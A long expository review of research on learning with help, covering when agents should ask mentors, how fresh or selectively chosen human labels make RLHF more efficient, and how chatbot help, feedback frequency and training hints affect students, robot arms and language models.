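The agent learns a default policy from the mentor's answers. Before following it, the agent looks for the most similar situation in which the mentor chose the action it is about to take. If that situation is too different from the current one, the agent asks the mentor. Otherwise it acts, and the assumption about similar situations limits the harm if the action is wrong. The agent also occasionally asks at random, which lets it correct its default policy in situations that seem familiar.

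Over T steps, the number of questions grows no faster than T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions the agent needs to describe a situation. The average gap between the agent's reward and the mentor's shrinks to zero as T grows. The guarantee is relative to the mentor, so an agent with a reckless mentor may end up just as reckless.

Dividing the bound by T gives the share of steps on which the agent asks, T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table leaves out constant factors, so it shows how the bound changes with n but does not predict how many questions an agent would ask.

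| Dimensions | Share of steps with a question, over a million steps | How much longer a run must be to halve the share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 2 | 10% | 64 times |
| 10 | 53% | about 4 million times |

A robot with a camera may need far more than ten dimensions, so the agent could still depend on its mentor for any practical length of time. Plaut and colleagues call the bound "only barely sublinear" when n is large and say the algorithm is not ready for practical use. They expect giving the agent some data before it starts to considerably reduce the number of questions it asks.

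### When the learner is confidently wrong

The guaranteed limit on harm holds only if the agent recognises unfamiliar situations. An X-ray with a 3.1 mm spot looks very similar to one with a 3 mm spot. If the risk of cancer rose sharply above 3 mm, an agent that had learned about the 3 mm spot and compared only the sizes would treat the 3.1 mm spot as familiar and act without asking.

In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show how this can happen in a video game. They trained an agent on levels where a coin was always at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent had learned to run right and often went past the coin. It could ask an expert agent for the next move when it was uncertain about its own.

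Asking for help improved the agent's results, but the agent asked mostly at the right-hand wall, after it had already missed the coin. Asking at random worked better than asking based on any of the five measures of uncertainty about the next move, probably because some of the random questions came early enough to prevent the mistake. Using the agent's internal representation of the game to detect unusual situations, and asking then, worked only about as well as asking at random.

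The researchers then trained two detectors on the test levels to see how well an ideal detector could do. The one that used the game screen triggered requests on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The one that used only the agent's internal representation triggered requests less often when the coin was present (6.1% of steps) than when it was absent (13.4%). Because running right had always been enough, the agent had apparently never learned to represent the coin and so could not be uncertain about it. A better threshold would not have fixed that.

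Designers also may not know in advance which situations will cause trouble. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) built tests for this harder case. The agent is placed in environments that differ from those it trained in, and it must decide when to hand control to an expert it didn't work with during training.

Language models have a similar problem when their instructions are incomplete. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed or obscured three to five necessary facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. A model could ask for a missing fact, and a program playing a human colleague supplied it if the question was specific enough. Each model had three attempts at each task. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks with full information but only 39.3% when it had to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell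 from 86.0% to 5.3%. On the programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask.

The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, GPT-5.3-Codex asked about only 14% of the gaps and usually filled in the rest with its own assumptions. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 59%, but nearly two thirds of its questions were irrelevant. These models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

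Many gaps became visible only during the work, so asking everything at the start would not have solved the problem. When Claude Opus 4.6 had only the written task and could not look at the database, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. Training helped a smaller model with 32 billion parameters. The researchers rewarded it for finding gaps without asking irrelevant questions, and it asked better questions and completed more tasks, including tasks of a kind it had not trained on.

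## Do frequent updates or better-chosen questions save more human labels?

In RLHF, a developer can try to get more from each human label by asking about the model's newest responses or by choosing the most informative questions. Supporters of frequent updates argue that labels become less useful as the model changes. Suppose a model starts out rambling and training soon makes it brief. Labels that favour brief answers over rambling ones were useful at first, but they can't help the model choose between two brief answers when one is wrong. Supporters of selection reply that a question about the newest responses can be useless too. If the model writes two nearly identical answers, a person's choice between them tells the developer almost nothing.

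A developer can do both. Frequent updates require people to be available throughout training, while choosing better questions requires extra computing and a reward model that can estimate its own uncertainty.

### The gain from fresh labels

Asghari and colleagues tested both frequent updates and better-chosen questions on a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters. They compared offline RLHF, which collects all labels before training, with periodic RLHF, online RLHF, and online RLHF that also chooses which pairs of responses to label. They used a simulated evaluator based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

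All three schedules that updated during training did much better than offline RLHF with the same number of labels. Comparing offline with periodic RLHF gives the clearest evidence about the effect of fresh labels, because periodic RLHF just repeats the offline procedure. Each round adds 25,600 labels on the newest policy's responses, then retrains the reward model and the policy from their starting points using all the labels so far.

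That retraining takes more computation when periods are short, because every round processes the old labels again. With 200,000 labels split into eight rounds, the developers process about 4.5 times as many labels as they would in a single round. With a round after every 64 labels, they would process about 1,560 times as many. Online RLHF avoids this repetition by making small adjustments to the existing models after each batch.

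Online RLHF also differs from offline RLHF in ways unrelated to freshness. For example, it trains the policy on the contrast between the responses the reward model ranks best and worst out of 16, while the offline version uses random pairs.

Earlier online methods had a serious flaw. The win rate against the starting model rose for a while, then collapsed. Developers could go back to a version from before the collapse or lower the learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies cost performance. They instead added a small positive number, which they call an "affirmative nudge", to every training signal:

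signal = predicted probability of winning − 1/2 + nudge

In the earlier example, the better response had a signal of +0.23 and the worse one −0.23. Adding a nudge of 0.02 (an invented value) to both would change these to +0.25 and −0.21. One plausible reason this helps is that the original signals cancel exactly, so training pushes the worse response down as hard as it pushes the better one up. Some of the probability the worse response loses may then go to responses that no one has judged.

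### Choosing the pair with the most disagreement

An ordinary reward model gives each response one score, without estimating how reliable it is. Asghari and colleagues added an ensemble of 100 small networks that share most of the reward model. Each network has a fixed random part and a part that learns from the labels. Training makes the networks' predictions agree on the kinds of response that the evaluator has already judged, while the random parts make them differ on other kinds. Their disagreement therefore indicates which responses have scores that the labels don't yet determine. The ensemble adds less than 5% to the size of the model.

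The policy's 16 responses to each prompt make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every member predicts the probability that the evaluator will choose the first response. The program then sends the evaluator the pair with the highest variance in these predictions.

Suppose an ensemble has four members. For one pair, all four predict 0.5, so the variance is 0. For another, they predict 0.1, 0.1, 0.9 and 0.9, so the variance is 0.16. The average prediction is 0.5 for both pairs, so a single reward model might not distinguish them. But all four members predict a toss-up for the first pair and disagree about the second, so a human label for the second will be evidence against two of them.

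In a real example, the prompt asked whether a passage about water in food was positive or negative. The pair of answers with the least variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral."

Online RLHF picks a random pair from the same 16 responses, so comparing it with this method nearly isolates the effect of selection. The reward models' final layers also differed, but the researchers found that this change did not help the other schedules. Choosing pairs instead of picking them at random further improved the win rate by a large margin. Earlier studies of selection, which used a narrower range of prompts, reported two- to fivefold savings in labels.

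### Tenfold in the experiment, a thousandfold in the projection

The full method performed as well with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did with 200,000. This tenfold saving combines the effects of fresh labels, the nudge, the new way of training the policy and the choice of pairs, so it doesn't show how much fresh labels or the choice of pairs contributed alone.

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method with one million labels would match offline RLHF with one billion, a thousandfold saving. They fitted the same formula to each method's results:

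win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and a and b are constants fitted separately for each method. A larger b means the remaining losses shrink faster as labels accumulate. The tenfold and thousandfold figures together imply that b is about 2.2 times as large for the full method as for offline RLHF. If the true ratio were 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold. Under the formula, both win rates keep rising towards 100%, but either could level off sooner. The experiments stopped at about 200,000 labels, so the thousandfold figure is a guess about results far beyond the data.

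The simulated evaluator was at least somewhat inconsistent, although it never got tired. It chose at random according to its predicted probabilities, so it sometimes picked the response it scored lower.

### When fresh comparisons are uninformative

Li and Yan (2025) prove in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* that labels on a model's current responses can be useless for a very long time. They study optimistic methods, which favour responses that might turn out to be very good.

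Suppose a prompt has three possible responses. A is worth 1, while B and C are worth 0, but the evaluator has so far compared only B with C. An optimistic method can assume that B and C are both much better than A, because no label contradicts this. The policy then produces B or C almost every time, so the next question compares B with C again. None of these labels shows that A is better, even though each comes from the current policy.

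Li and Yan show that one such method, VPO, has at least a 16% chance of getting stuck like this. The time it stays stuck grows exponentially with the largest possible reward divided by β, the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The policy stays poor for about 11,000 rounds if that ratio is 10, and for over 240 million if it is 20.

Once the policy has improved, its responses nearly always beat those from the starting model, so labels comparing the two don't show which of the new responses is best. Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the version just before it.

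With this method, the total shortfall from the best policy over T rounds grows roughly as T^((β+1)/(β+2)), provided the starting model is not too far from human preferences. With β = 0.02, which is realistic for RLHF, the exponent is about 0.505, so four times as many rounds roughly halves the average shortfall per round. The proof covers only a fixed list of responses to a single prompt, which is a much simpler problem than training a language model.

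### AERO and the choice of prompts

Asghari and colleagues choose a pair for every prompt, even when the reward model could already predict the evaluator's answer. In *AERO*, Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) let the reward model label the prompts on which its ensemble mostly agrees and send only the others to the evaluator. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (2025) had applied a similar rule to AI feedback, using a strong language model to judge only the pairs the reward model was uncertain about.

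In AERO, the policy writes 20 responses to each of 128 prompts. The reward model has 20 heads, small networks that each score every response, and each head votes for the response it scores highest. The program measures disagreement by vote entropy:

VE = −Σ p × ln(p)

where p is the share of votes for a response and the sum runs over all the responses that got votes. If all 20 heads vote for the same response, the entropy is 0. If they split 18 to 2, it is 0.33, and if they split 10, 6 and 4, it is 1.03. In a run that the researchers examined in detail, the median was 0.41 on average and the 90th percentile was 1.04, so a three-way split like the last one was unusual.

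The program then divides the prompts into a low group and a high group. It chooses the dividing point that maximises

(share in low group) × (share in high group) × (difference between group averages)²

Suppose four prompts have entropies of 0, 0.2, 0.9 and 1.1. Splitting them in the middle gives two groups whose average entropies differ by 0.9, so the variance between groups is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9², or about 0.20. Either other split gives about 0.10. The middle split separates the groups most, so the last two prompts go to the evaluator.

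For those prompts, the program again looks for a pair that the heads disagree about, and the evaluator's choice trains both the reward model and the policy. For the low group, the reward model labels the pair it is most confident about. Only the policy trains on these labels, because training the reward model on its own labels could reinforce its mistakes.

Singhal and colleagues compared AERO with three other online methods. Online DPO trains the policy directly on labels, without a separate reward model. COPO adds a bonus to DPO for unfamiliar responses. SEA, like AERO, uses an ensemble to choose pairs, but the ensemble does only about 30% of the labelling. The scores below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on AlpacaEval 2.0, which uses an AI judge. They are corrected for response length.

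| Model and measure | Online DPO | COPO | SEA | AERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, labels used | 64,000 | 64,000 | 45,300 | 31,500 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, score | 12.9% | 12.5% | 14.2% | 15.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, labels used | 64,000 | 64,000 | 45,300 | 27,300 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, score | 8.8% | 11.1% | 11.5% | 11.7% |
| Llama-3-8B, labels used | 38,400 | 38,400 | 27,300 | 18,300 |
| Llama-3-8B, score | 40.5% | 38.9% | 44.4% | 44.4% |

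AERO used about half as many labels as online DPO and COPO, and 30% to 40% fewer than SEA, while scoring at least as high. All four methods collected labels on responses from the current model, so how recent the responses were can't explain the difference. On a second test, Arena-Hard, none of the trained 8B models clearly beat the model they started from.

A control experiment gives better evidence that the choice of prompts matters. The researchers sent the evaluator the same share of prompts as AERO did, but picked them at random. Averaged over three runs, AERO had a higher win rate than the control at every number of labels they compared.

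AERO may still use many more labels than necessary. In the main experiment, its usual rule sent about 46% of prompts to the evaluator. When the researchers fixed the share at 15%, a single run reached a 66.2% win rate against the starting model with 10,400 labels, compared with about 64% with 27,000 labels under the usual rule. The researchers ran the random control only at the higher share, so these results don't show whether careful selection still matters at 15%.

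The reward model's labels matched the evaluator's choice on only 76.4% of 6,381 pairs, even though the model should have been most reliable on these pairs.

AERO also needs more computing. Three runs took about 160 GPU-hours, compared with 67 for online DPO, but used about 110,000 fewer labels. Lambert's low estimate of the price of a human label is $1. At that price, the extra computing would cancel the saving only if a GPU-hour cost more than about $1,000.

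Choosing which examples to label has also reduced the number of step labels that a reward model needs. *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that a model trained on chosen examples matched the usual method with half the labelling budget and beat random selection by 3.3% at that budget.

### How much selection can save in theory

How many labels can be saved depends on how much the questions differ in difficulty. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (Zhao and Jun, 2026) studies a learner that must identify which response people prefer in every pair of a fixed collection. The learner estimates the log-odds for each pair, which are positive if people prefer the first response and negative if they prefer the second.

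Suppose the estimate for one pair is 2.0, give or take 1.5, and the estimate for another is 0.1, give or take 0.5. The first pair's winner is already clear because its whole range is above zero, while the second pair's range includes zero. Many methods would still ask about the first pair because its estimate is less precise. Zhao and Jun subtract the size of each estimate from its margin of error and ask about the pair with the largest result. That gives −0.5 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second, so they would ask about the second.

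One analysis works out the saving for d unrelated pairs, where people have a clear preference in all but one. The remaining pair is nearly a tie, with log-odds of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a method that tries to make every estimate equally precise needs about d/ε² labels, while a method that chooses its questions needs about d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200. If all 100 pairs were equally close to a tie, however, both methods would need about 10,000, and choosing questions would save almost nothing.

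Zhao and Jun also prove a minimum number of labels for any method that reliably identifies every winner. For a more complex version of their method, the main term in the label count is close to this minimum unless some preferences are very one-sided. Again ignoring constants and logarithms, that term is at most about 1.2 times the minimum if no response wins more than 88% of the time, and at most about 19 times the minimum if some win 99.3% of the time.

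In a test on human preference labels that Anthropic had already collected, the simpler rule produced more accurate reward models than random selection and four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. The evidence is useful because the labels came from people, but those people had not labeled the questions in the order the rule chose. The responses also came from a fixed collection, so the test doesn't measure the effect of freshness.

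Zhao and Jun's theory allocates many labels to near-ties, while AERO discards pairs when its heads typically put the chance of either response winning between 29% and 71%. A complete ranking has to settle near-ties, which takes many labels. If people prefer one response 52% of the time, an evaluator needs about 4,900 independent labels to detect the preference by the usual statistical standards, compared with about 47 if they prefer it 70% of the time. But a policy that picks the slightly worse of two nearly equal responses loses very little, so a developer who mainly wants a better policy can usually skip the near-ties.

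### When random questions do as well

Random questions compete well with chosen ones because a policy's current responses already vary and are relevant to what it needs to learn. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compared random and chosen pairs of responses in online DPO, on models with up to seven billion parameters, and found no consistent advantage from selection. When GPT-5 mini judged harmlessness, Qwen3-1.7B beat its starting version 85% of the time after training on random pairs and 66% after training on chosen ones. When a strong reward model was the judge, the figures were 61% and 62%.

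Selecting pairs instead of drawing them at random sometimes prevented a collapse in accuracy. When Gemma-2B trained with a safety-focused reward model, its accuracy on general benchmarks fell by an average of 9.6 percentage points with random pairs and hardly changed with selected pairs. Each condition had only three runs, though, and the average drop was large because some of the random runs went very badly. Selection also lengthened each round of questions and training from nine seconds to three minutes.

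These results count against only one selection rule, which differs greatly from the one used at Google DeepMind. Oh and colleagues first chose the prompts for which the policy's responses were most uncertain, then chose the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward, where the model already strongly favors one response. Asghari and colleagues chose pairs on which an ensemble disagreed. They also used each label to improve a reward model that then scored many other responses, whereas in DPO a label trains the policy only on the pair it describes. Either difference might explain why selection helped in one study but not the other.

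SPARQ, the robot method that asked for help when progress stalled, also did no better than random questions, though its task was too easy for timing to matter much. AERO's random control and the human labels from Anthropic show that selection can work, but a developer needs to test a selection rule against random questions before adopting it. If a developer can do only one, frequent updates seem safer than better-chosen questions, because every schedule with fresh labels beat offline RLHF at Google DeepMind, including the two that chose pairs at random.

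### What a test with people would need

Google DeepMind and the AERO researchers used programs as evaluators, and AERO's evaluator always gave the same answer to the same question. People are less consistent, and they may find the questions a selection rule prefers the hardest to answer. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (Zhou and Biyik, 2026) presents a faster way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty and choose questions for simulated control tasks. The method generally needed no more labels than rival methods, and often fewer. But with labels from crowd workers, none of the methods tested did better with chosen questions than with random ones.

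A fair test would compare four versions of a model, one trained on each combination of fresh or old responses and chosen or random pairs, with everything else the same. At $1 per label, four runs with 20,000 labels each would cost $80,000. Checking the tenfold saving directly would also require an offline run with 200,000 labels, for another $200,000.

The same people should answer questions for all four versions in a mixed order, without knowing which version each question is for. Otherwise one version might get more of its labels from people at the end of a long session. The researchers should also repeat some questions to measure consistency, since noisy labels could cancel the benefit of choosing better questions. They would need to record how long each answer takes, because a method that halves the number of labels saves no working time if each chosen pair takes twice as long to judge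 as a random one. People who gave no training labels should judge the final models.

The test would also have to measure how quickly people can respond. Collecting 20,000 labels in batches of 64 takes 313 rounds. Training would last six years if a vendor delivered one batch a week, as many now do with much larger batches, and more than ten months at one batch a day. Developers would need either labellers who work while the model trains or larger batches, which make the labels less fresh. Repeating the experiment with several batch sizes would show how much of the saving remains when people can keep up with the schedule.

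## Does help during training leave the learner weaker without it?

A learner can improve quickly with help, and on few labels, but still do badly once the help is gone. Supporters of delayed or faded feedback expect this when help is frequent, though reviews of motor learning could not confirm it. Chatbots that solve whole problems give much stronger help, and researchers have tested what happens when students lose access to one.

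### Students who practised with a chatbot

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, ran an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four 90-minute mathematics sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam on very similar problems. The researchers randomly assigned whole classes to practise in one of three ways:

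- with only their textbooks and notes
- with GPT Base, a chat program much like ChatGPT that ran on GPT-4 and would give full solutions
- with GPT Tutor, which used the same model but had instructions to give hints instead of solutions, along with the correct answer and a teacher's notes on common mistakes

| Practice condition | Practice score | Exam score |
|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and notes | 28.4% | 32.1% |
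| GPT Base | 42.1% | 26.7% |
| GPT Tutor | 64.5% | 31.7% |

The scores for the two chatbot groups are the textbook group's average plus the estimated effect of the chatbot. Compared with the textbook group, GPT Base raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%, with a 95% interval of roughly 3% to 30% for the loss. GPT Tutor's guardrails removed almost all of the loss. But its students scored more than twice as high as the textbook group in practice and no better in the exam, so their practice scores were a very poor guide to what they had learned. Students with GPT Base didn't think they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor thought they had done better in the exam.

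Bastani and colleagues think the students with GPT Base were copying. GPT Base was right only 51% of the time when the researchers sent it the students' most common message, "What is the answer?" Its arithmetic errors lowered practice scores about as much as its logical errors, although students who were reading the solutions should have caught more of the arithmetic errors. If wrong explanations had misled students, those students should have done worse on the exam problems that matched the ones GPT Base got wrong. The researchers found no clear sign of this, but their estimate is too imprecise to rule out harm from the wrong answers.

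### Does the result hold up?

A chatbot that is always right can do similar harm. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave people recruited online fraction or reading problems. Half had GPT-5 in a sidebar, loaded with the solutions. After 10 to 15 minutes the researchers removed it without warning, and everyone got three more problems, which they could solve or skip.

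| Experiment | People analysed | Solved after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, improved design | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment exaggerates the loss. The researchers excluded people who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed weak participants from the group without AI but kept those who reached three only with the AI's help. The second experiment screened people with a test before practice instead, and the gap between the groups shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The smaller gap was still statistically significant, but the difference in how often the groups skipped problems was not.

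In that second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly asked it for answers, and this group solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI. The two groups had done equally well before practice. But participants chose how to use the AI, and their pay didn't depend on correct answers, so the groups may have differed in other ways, such as how much they cared about the task.

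Other experiments have found that access to AI helps. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to read about an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher than the others on a test taken without it immediately afterwards, and 5.1 points higher a week later. More of them cheated on the first test, which might explain about a third of the gain on that test.

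The task probably explains much of the difference from the Turkish results. The Turkish students needed practice solving problems, and GPT Base could solve the problems for them. The undergraduates used AI to save time on writing and spent more of their time reading and searching. The knowledge test covered what they had read about. How they used AI also seems to have mattered. Those who asked it to explain things kept a gain of 0.29 standard deviations after a week, compared with 0.19 for those who had it do the work, although neither figure is statistically significant on its own.

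Contractor and Reyes also pooled results from 13 randomised experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. Some of those experiments tested specially designed tutors, so the average depends heavily on which designs researchers chose to test. For example, Pardos and Bhandari (2024) found that people learned more mathematics with ChatGPT-written help than with no help (*ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help*). In coding classes, Lehmann, Cornelius and Sting (2024) found both positive and negative effects across three studies (*AI Meets the Classroom*).

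These experiments lasted hours or weeks at most. The main evidence on longer use is *The Generative AI Learning Penalty* (Strömberg, Lei and Wu, 2026), which followed 26,811 Chinese secondary-school students through up to 30 months of records. It compared how results changed among students who started using AI and among those who never did. Six months after starting, AI users scored 18% higher on homework but 20% lower in monthly exams, and spent 45 minutes on an assignment instead of 64. The loss in entrance exams took about two years to reach its full size. Around four fifths of the users had high homework scores and exceptionally short homework times, and most of the loss was among them. Users who spent as long on homework as other students lost little.

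Students in this study chose when to start using AI. A student who was losing interest in school might have taken up AI and done worse in exams for that reason, so AI may not have caused the whole fall in results.

None of this research compared frequent with infrequent feedback. In the fraction experiments, everyone saw the correct solution after a wrong answer, so the people without AI also got immediate outcome feedback. Only the AI group could get the answer before trying. The losses are good evidence against help that replaces the student's attempt, but not against quick feedback after an attempt.

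### Robot arms whose mistakes a program undid

Researchers can vary how often simulated robots get help while keeping the content of that help the same. Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero (2022) did this with five simulated robot arms in *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning*. Two were modelled on the arm of NAO, a small humanoid robot, and three on an industrial arm made by KUKA. The arms had between two and seven joints each.

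The arm had to bring its hand to a target, and it earned a reward of 1 for reaching it and 0 otherwise. After each movement, a program checked whether the hand had moved further from the target. If so, the program could report a mistake, and the arm would then undo the movement and try another. These reports did not affect the reward. The researchers set the probability of feedback at 11 levels from 0 to 0.99, trained 20 agents at each level on each arm, and tested them all without feedback.

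The next table shows two of the arms. The researchers compared the groups each time the fastest group first reached a certain failure rate. Each figure is an arm's failure rate minus that of agents that never got feedback, in percentage points, so negative numbers mean fewer missed targets. "None" means the difference was not statistically significant.

| Failure rate of the fastest group | NAO, four joints, 0.5 | NAO, four joints, 0.99 | KUKA, seven joints, 0.5 | KUKA, seven joints, 0.99 |
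|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −33.8 | −49.8 | −28.2 | +21.4 |
| 25% | −36.9 | −40.4 | −16.4 | +61.2 |
| 10% | −7.0 | −5.7 | none | +80.7 |
| 5% | −2.1 | none | −6.4 | +7.2 |
| Best result at any point in training | none | +3.2 | −6.9 | −1.8 |

On the four-joint NAO arm, agents with near-constant feedback had a huge early advantage but ended up slightly behind. The pattern was almost reversed on the seven-joint KUKA arm. When the fastest group was missing one target in ten, the agents with near-constant feedback were still missing about nine in ten. But they kept improving steadily while agents with little or moderate feedback stalled and for a while got worse, and their best result was slightly better than that of agents trained without feedback. A researcher who stopped the comparison when the fastest group reached a 10% miss rate would have missed this improvement and concluded that near-constant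 feedback severely harms learning.

The best result with near-constant feedback beat the best result without feedback on three of the five arms and lost on the other two, by only about two to four percentage points. Feedback therefore had its largest effects on how fast the agents learned, and there is little sign of a lasting weakness. Some of the KUKA agents were still improving when training ended, so their final ranking could have changed.

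The comparison slightly favours agents trained without feedback, because Harnack and colleagues tuned the learning settings for those agents and used the same settings at every other level of feedback. Agents with frequent feedback might have done better with settings tuned for them.

### When the teacher makes the task too easy

Harnack and colleagues suggest that near-constant feedback makes the task too easy and reduces exploration. If the program undoes nearly every wrong movement, the arm rarely reaches the positions those movements lead to. In the test, nothing undoes its mistakes, so one bad movement can leave it in a position it has hardly ever practised from. The researchers say this applies mainly to teachers that correct mistakes by undoing them. They inferred the loss of exploration from the results and did not measure it directly.

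The researchers did measure how much the feedback simplified each task. They took untrained agents, kept them from learning, and divided their failure rate with feedback by their failure rate without it. Suppose untrained agents miss 80% of targets without feedback and 68% with feedback on half of their mistakes. The ratio is 0.68/0.80, or 0.85. If more frequent feedback cut their failure rate to 40%, the ratio would be 0.5.

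Early in training, the best feedback level on each arm gave a ratio between about 0.78 and 0.95. Levels that gave much lower ratios tended to slow learning. The probabilities that produced the best ratios ranged from 0.2 to 0.8, which may be why earlier studies disagreed so much about the ideal frequency. The rule is promising because a designer can calculate the ratio before training starts. But the researchers derived the range from the same five arms, so it still needs testing on new tasks.

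The best level of feedback also changed during training. The four-joint NAO arm did best with a lot of feedback at first and less later, as supporters of fading would predict. On the two-joint KUKA arm, however, feedback slowed early learning but improved the results late in training. The researchers therefore trained new KUKA agents with no feedback at first, then raised the probability of feedback to 0.5 at the 14th pass through the training targets and to 0.99 at the 18th. Performance dipped after each change, but over the whole run these agents did better than agents with a fixed level of feedback.

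This rising schedule shows that fading is not always best, though the researchers chose it after seeing how the fixed levels performed and tried it on only one arm. An agent that first learns by itself to reach targets roughly may already have encountered most of the awkward positions, and later feedback can then refine its movements.

### Language models that trained with hints

Hints in the prompt during training can leave a language model weaker without them, just as a chatbot can leave a student weaker. In *LANG*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a seven-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems in several languages, always including part of a written solution in the prompt. The model earned more reward during training than one trained without hints, but it did worse when tested without them. Its answers also became longer, mostly through repetition.

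Fan and colleagues then withdrew the hints gradually. At training step t, the prompt contained this share of the written solution:

share = ½ × (1 + cos(πt/T))

The model saw the whole solution at the start of training, 85% of it a quarter of the way to the step where hints stopped, 50% halfway and 15% at three quarters. Hints stopped earlier in languages where the model was already solving enough problems. The resulting model gave a correct answer, entirely in the language of the question, on 28.6% of the problems in one test. A model trained without hints, but with a reward for staying in the right language, did so on 26.3%. Fading hints therefore did somewhat better than no hints here, while constant hints had done worse.

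Hints that never disappear don't always do harm. In *QuestA* (2025), which introduced the method that Fan and colleagues adapted, a model trained with partial solutions as hints averaged 63.3% on mathematics tests without hints, compared with 60.4% for a model trained on the same problems with no hints. However, QuestA shortened its hints partway through training, and its starting model may have needed them less than Fan and colleagues' model, which was trying to reason in languages it knew poorly. AutoScaffold's results fall between those of the other two studies, since hints in every group left its student about level with ordinary training.

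Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, offer a way to predict which hints will cause problems once they are removed. Suppose a model can't simplify x² − 5x + 6. The hint "try factoring" suggests a step that the model could have thought of alone, while a hint that gives the factors, (x − 2)(x − 3), does the factoring for it. Both hints may lead to a correct answer, but the model would be unlikely to write the second solution without the hint.

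Their measure, hint reliance, captures this difference. For each correct solution the model writes with a hint, they take the logarithm of its probability given the question and the hint, and subtract the logarithm of its probability given the question alone. The average over the correct solutions is ρ, and they prove that

p ≥ q × exp(−ρ)

where q is the model's success rate with the hint and p its success rate without it. If the model succeeds 60% of the time with a hint and ρ is 1, it must succeed at least 22% of the time without the hint. If ρ is 5, the guarantee falls to 0.4%, which is practically no guarantee at all.

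The formula applies to a model at one moment and doesn't prove that training on low-reliance hints will improve the model. Xia and colleagues tested this by training a second model to write hints, rewarding it for hints that had low reliance and produced a mixture of right and wrong answers. Student models trained with these hints did better across several benchmarks than those trained without hints or with earlier hint methods. *Self-Hinting Language Models Enhance Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a simpler precaution. The program adds hints only when all of the model's unaided attempts at a problem get the same score, and stops once the scores vary.

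### Do people and models get weaker for the same reasons?

Borges and colleagues use a framework called FELT (feedback, errors, learner and task) to work out which parts of educational theory might carry over to language models. In this framework, a student's prior knowledge corresponds to the model's size and earlier training, and the way a student processes feedback corresponds to the training algorithm. They leave out emotions, mixed motives and a sense of control because they see no counterpart to these in current models. Their paper is an argument with no experiment on timing, and they acknowledge that researchers still have to test how timing affects language models. They suggest that any part of the framework that fails may reflect a real difference between models and people.

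Forgetting over time can't explain the losses in the Turkish school or the fraction experiments, because the tests came straight after practice. Forgetting matters more for the spacing effect, which a pause in training can't reproduce in a language model. But a model can lose a skill when later training changes the same parameters. Some of the robot arms got worse after reaching their best performance, possibly because their networks had become less able to adjust to new errors. On three of the five arms, frequent feedback seemed to prevent this decline.

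Motivation has a measurable effect on people. Liu and colleagues suggest that fast answers make unaided work feel slower and harder, and that people who don't struggle through problems never find out what they can do. But extra skipping can't explain the whole gap in performance. In the first fraction experiment, people who had used AI solved 17 percentage points fewer problems and skipped 9 points more. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap, and the proportion is similar in the other two experiments. A model trained with hints has no comparable reluctance to try but can still do worse without them, so help can do harm without reducing motivation.

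Self-checking is easier to compare between students and models. The Turkish students copied arithmetic errors that they could probably have caught, because nothing during practice made them check. A model can also check its work before answering, but training will reinforce the habit only if checking leads to more reward. If a hint already makes the answer right, checking adds no reward. Borges and colleagues propose asking a model to look for errors in its own answer before it gets any feedback. They knew of nobody who had tried this. A single correction could then train both the answer and the check. The delay before feedback matters because the model does extra work in it, however little time that takes.

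Help can reduce exploration in both human and AI learners. A student who copies a solution never tries a wrong method and finds out why it fails, and a robot arm whose errors are corrected for it never learns to recover from them. But help can also widen exploration. A hint may lead a model to its first correct solution to a problem it had always failed alone. Whether help reduces exploration depends on how hard the task would be without it, which Harnack and colleagues' ratio is meant to measure.

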